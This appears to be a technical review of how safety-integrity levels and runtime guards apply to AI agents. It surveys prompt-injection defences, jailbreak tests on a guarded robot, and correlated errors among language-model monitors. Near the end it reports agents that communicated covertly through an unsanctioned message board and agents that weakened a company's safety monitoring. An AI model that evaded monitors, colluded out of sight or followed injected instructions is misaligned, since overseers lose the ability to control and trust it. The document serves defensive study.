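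They are sceptical of safeguards inside a language model, because an error in how the model interprets the situation, such as what a table is for, will probably affect the safeguard too. They want developers to provide connections for external guards designed for each application. They also favour outputs that a conventional tool can check, such as program code or a formal proof, because the check doesn't depend on how the model produced them. This suits coding agents well if the check covers what matters, since a program can pass every test of its calculations and still send the customer list to the wrong address.

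Bloomfield and Rushby also describe language models as "model-free", meaning that their output is not based on an explicit model of the world, and expect them to fail often as a result. This is the weakest part of their case, and they qualify it by allowing that implicit models may emerge in training. The argument for guards does not depend on it, because even if a language model were right almost every time, its developers would still not understand it well enough to support a claim of one failure in a million.

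They are much less hopeful about guards for general-purpose tools, because nobody has specified what the tool is for. A request to rewrite a text may come from someone polishing an essay in a second language or from a plagiarist. They write that building a world model that could tell the difference is "next to impossible" without information about how people will use the tool.

They consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at essentially all tasks. They rely instead on aligning its goals with human ones and on resilience, which means detecting damage early and helping society recover. But they say that resilience does not directly apply to irreversible harm. Their method therefore offers the least help with existential risks, even though they suggest that these might require the strictest target, a failure rate of around 10⁻¹².

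### How much a guard has to understand

The most serious objection to guards, which arises from the difficulty with general-purpose tools, is that a guard for an open-ended task may need nearly as much understanding as the agent it guards.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old test data", and the agent issues a command to delete a table called orders_2019. This may be exactly what the user wanted, or it may destroy records that the accountants have to keep. A guard can't distinguish these cases from the command alone. It also needs information about what the user meant, which programs still read the table and what tax law requires. A guard that can use this information is in effect another agent, and its developers have no better evidence for a high integrity level than the first agent's developers have.

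A guard without that knowledge has to either refuse all deletions, which makes the agent useless for this job, or refer them to a person. If the agent requests 200 proper deletions for every harmful one, the person has to find the one harmful request in every 201.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a similar problem in mobile robots. An emergency stop is simple, but an evasive manoeuvre depends on perceiving the situation and anticipating how it could develop. An evasive function that meets its specification may still be unsafe in a case the developers did not foresee.

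Adding a rule to a guard after every incident can be a slow way to close such gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from the safety researcher Phil Koopman. One system has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands, but after a billion demands engineers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first and only about 1% of those in the second. Guards for agents are probably more like the second system, because requests in ordinary language vary so much.

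Koch gives a useful test for which requirements a simple guard can handle. A rule suits runtime enforcement if the relevant facts are available before the agent acts, the rule is clear-cut and the harm is hard to undo. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "only approved suppliers may receive orders" and "a person must approve purchases above €5,000" both qualify. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not qualify because it calls for judgement. Koch leaves it to audits, human review and the design of the ranking.

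Even precise rules need careful design. An agent that splits a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500 passes the threshold check twice, so the rule must total related orders. Koch also points out that a list of approved suppliers is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

The objection holds for harm that depends on the meaning of an action, but it is much weaker for assets that engineers can isolate. A database can copy a table before deleting it and keep the copy for 30 days, without any information about why the agent is deleting it. That would make the orders_2019 mistake recoverable. No comparable safeguard works for bad legal advice or for a security hole in otherwise good code.

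### Three layers with contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single guardrail can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it. Their reason is that the necessary information becomes available at different times:

- Before the agent observes the world, a *user layer* can check its plan against the instructions, policies and ethical rules.
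- After sensors report on the surroundings, an *operational layer* can check whether they are within the agent's operational design domain, and how much autonomy to allow.
- While the agent acts, a *functional layer* can keep its movements within physical limits.

In one example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 and bring water if needed. The user layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The operational layer finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks that visit. It also limits the robot's speed in a poorly lit corridor.

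Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, its guarantee also holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee is the next layer's assumption. With U, O and F for the three guarantees, the probability that all of them hold is:

P(U, O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If each of the three factors is 0.999, their product is about 0.997. Engineers who know only each layer's overall failure probability, and not how the failures are related, can add the three probabilities to get an upper bound on the chance that any layer fails. If each probability is 0.001, at least 99.7% of plans are safe.

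This is very different from the decomposition rules in industry, road vehicles and aviation. In a redundant pair, either part can prevent the accident, so a second part can make up for a weaker first one. Here, each layer checks something the others cannot, and a failure in any layer can cause harm. If we don't know how the failures are related, three equally good layers may each fail only about once in 3,000 to keep the total to one failure in 1,000. The architecture therefore doesn't justify lowering any layer's integrity level.

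The point about timing is sound, since a check at nine in the morning cannot establish that Room 15 will be open at two. But it shows only that something has to check at each stage. Bensalem and colleagues say that a single component that checks at every stage has merely rebuilt the three stages inside itself. This makes their claim hard to refute but less useful to a designer.

The design also loosely fits a coding agent. An operational layer could block changes to the live system during a software release. A functional layer would have no physical motion to control, but limiting how many records one command can change might serve a similar purpose. Checking is hardest at the user layer and requires the most understanding there, because the guard must decide whether a plan does what the user meant.

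The paper lists several open problems, including how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent and how to keep the contracts valid as conditions change. Without those estimates, the formula describes how the layers combine but can't be used to measure how safe the agent is.

### The numbers and one destructive command a day

In a hypothetical case, an agent works on a live database and proposes, on average, one destructive command a day that should not run. A permission gate checks every command, and the company will tolerate one loss of data in ten years. Ten years is 3,650 days, so the gate may miss one such command in 3,650, a PFD of about 0.00027. This is SIL 3 in the on-demand column of the SIL table.

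But a gate that faces a demand every day belongs in the hourly column. One dangerous failure in ten years, or 87,600 hours, gives a target of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a rate below 10⁻⁵, so the target falls just outside it. A stricter tolerance leaves the same gap between the columns.

| Tolerable loss | Share the gate may miss | On-demand column (does not apply) | Target per hour | Hourly column |
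|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 3,650 | SIL 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Just outside SIL 1 |
| Once in 100 years | 1 in 36,500 | SIL 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The difference comes entirely from the demand rate. A reactor trip with a PFD of 0.00027 and one demand a year allows one accident every 3,650 years, while the gate with the same PFD allows one every ten years. A supplier who advertised the gate as "SIL 3" would benefit from the reputation of equipment that allows 365 times fewer accidents, so the label is of little use unless the function and demand rate are stated with it.

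The hourly column does not suit the gate well either. It works for a relay that welds shut at some moment and stays that way until someone next reaches into the press. When a gate misjudges a command, the cause is a flaw that was there all along, not a breakdown at a particular hour. The hourly target only restates the company's tolerance in different units. If the agent's next version proposes ten destructive commands a day, the hourly target stays the same, but the gate can now miss no more than one in 36,500 to meet it. The gate's designers need the figure per command, and the tables assign no level to that figure when demands are so frequent.

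The gate is not easy to assure, even though it falls outside SIL 1. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one command in 3,650, testers need to run about 11,000 representative destructive commands through it without a miss. The agent would take 30 years to produce that many. Testers can write their own much faster, but then they have to argue that these resemble the ones the agent will propose.

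The numbers also depend on development methods that have no accepted counterpart for language models. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, finds major limitations in applying conventional software methods to AI. New techniques for AI should be as effective at each SIL as traditional techniques are for ordinary software, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points out that safety standards define no metric for effectiveness. Without one, nobody can show that a given set of tests and training methods is adequate for SIL 2.

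Bloomfield and Rushby match failure rates of about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ with the lower levels of the industrial and aviation standards, but call all such allocations speculative. They also report that assuring flight software at DAL A typically costs more than developing it. Their *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) adds that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that the techniques used for everyday systems do not scale up in rigour.

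The company can still use the arithmetic without the labels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that individual components need not reach the target rate by themselves. If the company also keeps backups, and restoring from them fails only once in 100 attempts, it can meet the target even if the gate misses about one destructive command in 37. About 110 test commands without a miss would demonstrate that rate. However, the company would have to restore its data about ten times a year.

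This calculation holds only if the gate and the backups fail independently. If the agent's account can also delete the backups, one command that the gate misses can destroy both copies of the data, and the company again needs a gate that misses no more than one command in 3,650.

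## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

In the database example, a permission gate had to miss no more than one destructive command in 3,650, or one in 37 if the company also had independent backups. Researchers have tested several kinds of gate around AI agents, mostly with tasks and attacks they wrote themselves. Their results show which designs can work and where they fail, but they give much less evidence of how often a gate would fail in service.

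### Hard gates and a weighted score

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract", a set of written conditions that an agent must meet before each consequential action. If any mandatory condition fails, or its result is unknown, the action cannot go ahead, however good everything else looks.

The usual alternative is a weighted risk score. Each detector that raises an alarm adds its weight to a total, and the system refuses the action once the total reaches a threshold τ:

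refuse if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ ≥ τ

Here wᵢ is the weight of detector i, and mᵢ is 1 if it raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't.

Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed file changes that a coding agent might propose. Half were harmless. Of the 87 harmful ones, 63 were meant to be blocked and 24 to be sent for human review. Both rules used the same three detectors, for writes outside the permitted folders, embedded passwords or keys, and tampering with tests. The score rule started with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, based on an example in a software vendor's documentation.

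At these settings, no single alarm can stop an action. An embedded password, for instance, scores only 0.30. The score rule admitted 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed review. Each of the seven it refused had set off two alarms, with a combined score of 0.70. The hard gates admitted none of the 63.

When Zabolotnii set the threshold to 0.05, however, the score rule made the same decision as the gates in every case. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, one alarm is enough to refuse an action, which is how the gates work. This was true of 30 of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds that Zabolotnii tried. With a higher threshold, at least one kind of alarm can't stop an action by itself. The advantage of gates is therefore that nobody can set the threshold too high.

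### Faults that no detector looked for

Zabolotnii wrote both the gates and the 174 cases, so the good result is partly circular. In the first run, the gates admitted 7 of the 24 changes that needed review. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors, the gates admitted none of the 24, but this result comes from the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

In a fairer test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote 124 new cases from the stated policy and a public description of the gates, without access to the gates' code. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 harmful changes, and the tuned score rule admitted the same 35.

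Some of these were not really failures. Two came from an error in the test setup, eleven contained placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six weakened a test in a way that the gates were not meant to catch. That leaves 16 misses among 62 harmful changes, or 26%. The misses included passwords split across several lines and configuration changes that silenced whole groups of tests.

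A fault that no detector recognises raises no alarm, so every gate passes and the weighted score is zero. No decision rule that relies on the detectors can catch such a fault, even if the rule's code is developed to a higher integrity level. The runway monitors had the same weakness, because good code could not make them recognise a kind of image degradation they did not measure.

Where a check runs also matters. A simpler check that only compared the declared file path with a list of permitted folders allowed 38 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked, including every change in which a permitted-looking path was a link to a forbidden location. A check at the file system, after the computer has followed the link, would not have this problem.

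Approvals can also go out of date, such as when an agent changes a file after a reviewer has approved it. In 18 scripted sequences, gates that checked only the current conditions made the right decision in 12. The full contract, which also records exactly what each reviewer approved, was right in all 18. However, in a further test, a separately written program that kept the same records matched the contract on all 72 decisions, so the benefit seems to come from the records rather than the rest of the contract.

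### Progent and CaMeL

Most tests of enforcement around agents use *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, places such attacks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a permission check between the agent and its tools. A policy lists the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them. In one example, a user wants the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy lets the agent read the emails and send a Slack message to that account, but not send email, so a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker has no effect.

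A language model writes the policy from the user's request and updates it as the agent learns more. A logic solver compares each update with the previous policy. Updates that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions need approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo added permissions, so a human reviewer would have few to check.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as before on both. These figures assume a careless user who approves every new permission. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

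The permission check is deterministic code, and engineers could plausibly develop it to a high integrity level. But a language model writes the policy, which is the check's specification. If the policy wrongly permits a payment, the check will let the payment through every time.

CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more strictly. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Another extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot use tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. A malicious email can still supply a false bank account number, but it cannot add a payment to the program, and the policy can reject an account number that came from an email.

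*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. The interpreter and the policy would have to meet the integrity level. That may be difficult because CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

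### Longer tasks and adapted attacks

AgentDojo suits defences that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require such a change, combined with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table shows results for agents built on two language models, with task completion measured without an attack.

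| Protection | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 52% | 21% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% | 25% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL fixes its program before the agent has read anything, so it could not complete any task. No attack succeeded in 560 cases, which would support a miss rate below about 0.5% if the attacks were representative, but a system that does nothing would have the same record. Progent struggled because the model that writes its policies often misjudged which tools a long task would need.

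Safeguards inside the model had the opposite weakness. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55% of the tasks but let 9% of the attacks succeed. That compromise may be sensible for an ordinary user, but a 9% attack success rate is far too high for a safety function.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks adapted to each of them. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a learned filter that had stopped every standard attack let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. Progent let only 7.7% succeed and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

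Adapted attacks are a serious problem for stating a PFD. An attacker can look for requests that a gate handles badly, whereas a reactor's pressure does not adapt to the weaknesses of its trip. A low miss rate on a fixed list of attacks may therefore hold only for that list.

Newer language models are better at resisting the standard attacks on their own. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models without added protection resisted all 20 attacks. Adding a strict list of approved payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. Better models reduce how often a gate has to stop an attack, but zero successes in 20 attacks is still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

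*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's command directly among the agent's commands, so the model's own resistance doesn't affect the test result. This is close to the reasoning behind the Simplex architecture, and it is the right test for a gate that must meet the full integrity level on its own.

Learned monitors can be less rigid than fixed permissions. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) combines a classifier trained on earlier runs, a list of trusted values and a language model that judges unclear cases. It blocked 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. If it missed destructive commands at the same rate as attacks, about one in 18, the database company would lose data twice as often as it can tolerate, even with backups.

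Blocking an unsafe action also does not guarantee a safe result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one experiment, and the reviewers rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty.

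### A robot with a formal guardrail

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail built for a wheeled robot whose route planner is a language model. RoboGuard was given three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

A separate language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies these rules to the robot's current map. It writes the results as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. If the map shows a person in a corridor, a formula might forbid driving into that corridor. Conventional software then checks the planner's proposed plan against the formulas and replaces it if it breaks any of them.

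Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposed, much as in the Simplex architecture. The proof does not show that the formulas forbid everything dangerous.

In simulation, prompts designed to overcome the planner's training to refuse harmful requests led to unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attackers could see its internal state. The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard. Each check used one language model query and about 4,300 tokens (short pieces of text).

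The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some cases depended on the model recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate comparison, the failure rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to write its formulas without first reasoning step by step. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. RoboGuard uses a different formal language, but the result suggests that language models are generally weak at this kind of translation.

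RoboGuard also stopped all 35 harmful instructions in tests on a real robot. The instructions were seven harmful behaviours in five wordings each, so the trials were not independent. Even 35 independent, representative trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 8%. RoboGuard's checking software could carry a high integrity level, but safety depends just as much on the map and on the model that writes the formulas.

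### Language models that make the same mistakes

A second language model is the obvious choice for checking actions that cannot be evaluated with fixed rules, but it adds protection only when it catches the first model's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a greater concern for anyone choosing one model to check another.

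These percentages cannot replace the correlation in the two-channel formula, because they do not measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose the checker is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then accept 24% of the first model's errors. The N+1 rule's credit of one SIL requires it to accept no more than 10%.

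Kim and colleagues also had each model judge others by comparing their answers with its own. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own were different. A weaker model that checks a stronger agent may therefore miss shared errors and also block good work.

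Choosing very different models only partly reduces the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar the writing of 38 models was in structure, then compared their wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Differences in what the writing meant had almost no effect on this score.

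Changing the form of the task can also make matching errors less common. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, the two had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time when written in the same language and 21.9% when written in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rate was 10.1% with the same language and 5.7% with different ones.

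AI models also share errors on tasks other than multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and judging is closer than forecasting to a monitor's task.

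Results from translation are more hopeful. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. In 195 of the 258 passages with an error, only one model's translation contained one. However, the researchers assessed only translations that stood out as unusual, so they could have missed errors that several models shared.

A company that wants credit for a second model should measure how many of its own agent's errors that model catches on the company's own tasks.

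### When isolation fails

Engineers must also show that agents cannot influence one another or their monitors. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces many kinds of agent failure to a boundary that did not hold, such as the one between data and instructions.

Two incidents in 2026 involved boundaries of this kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

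An assessor would have been wrong to treat those agents as independent channels or to assume that they could not reach the monitoring. In ISO 26262 terms, failures could spread between parts that were supposed to be separate, so the separation could not justify a lower ASIL for either part. The incidents do not show how often isolation fails, because calculating that rate would require a count of the times agents could have crossed the same boundaries but did not.

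### What a failure rate would require

Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent and its guards fail rarely enough to justify an integrity level. Dantas and colleagues found no system with a formal safety guarantee for whole tasks. The strongest guarantees, such as RoboGuard's, cover whether conventional software enforces its rules but not whether a language model wrote the right rules.

Larger tests alone would not fill this gap. Testing the database company's gate would take 11,000 representative commands, roughly 20 times as many cases as AgentDyn has. Even a gate that stopped all of them could fail later, because attackers might find requests the test left out.

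Zabolotnii outlines a more useful study. Two qualified reviewers would label the actions in records of real tasks, and the researchers would then introduce faults into copies of those records. They would compare the new gate with a conventional system that uses the same detectors, counting the harmful actions each let through, the harmless actions each stopped, and the delay to people waiting for the work. With enough representative tasks, they could estimate a miss rate for one agent in one job.
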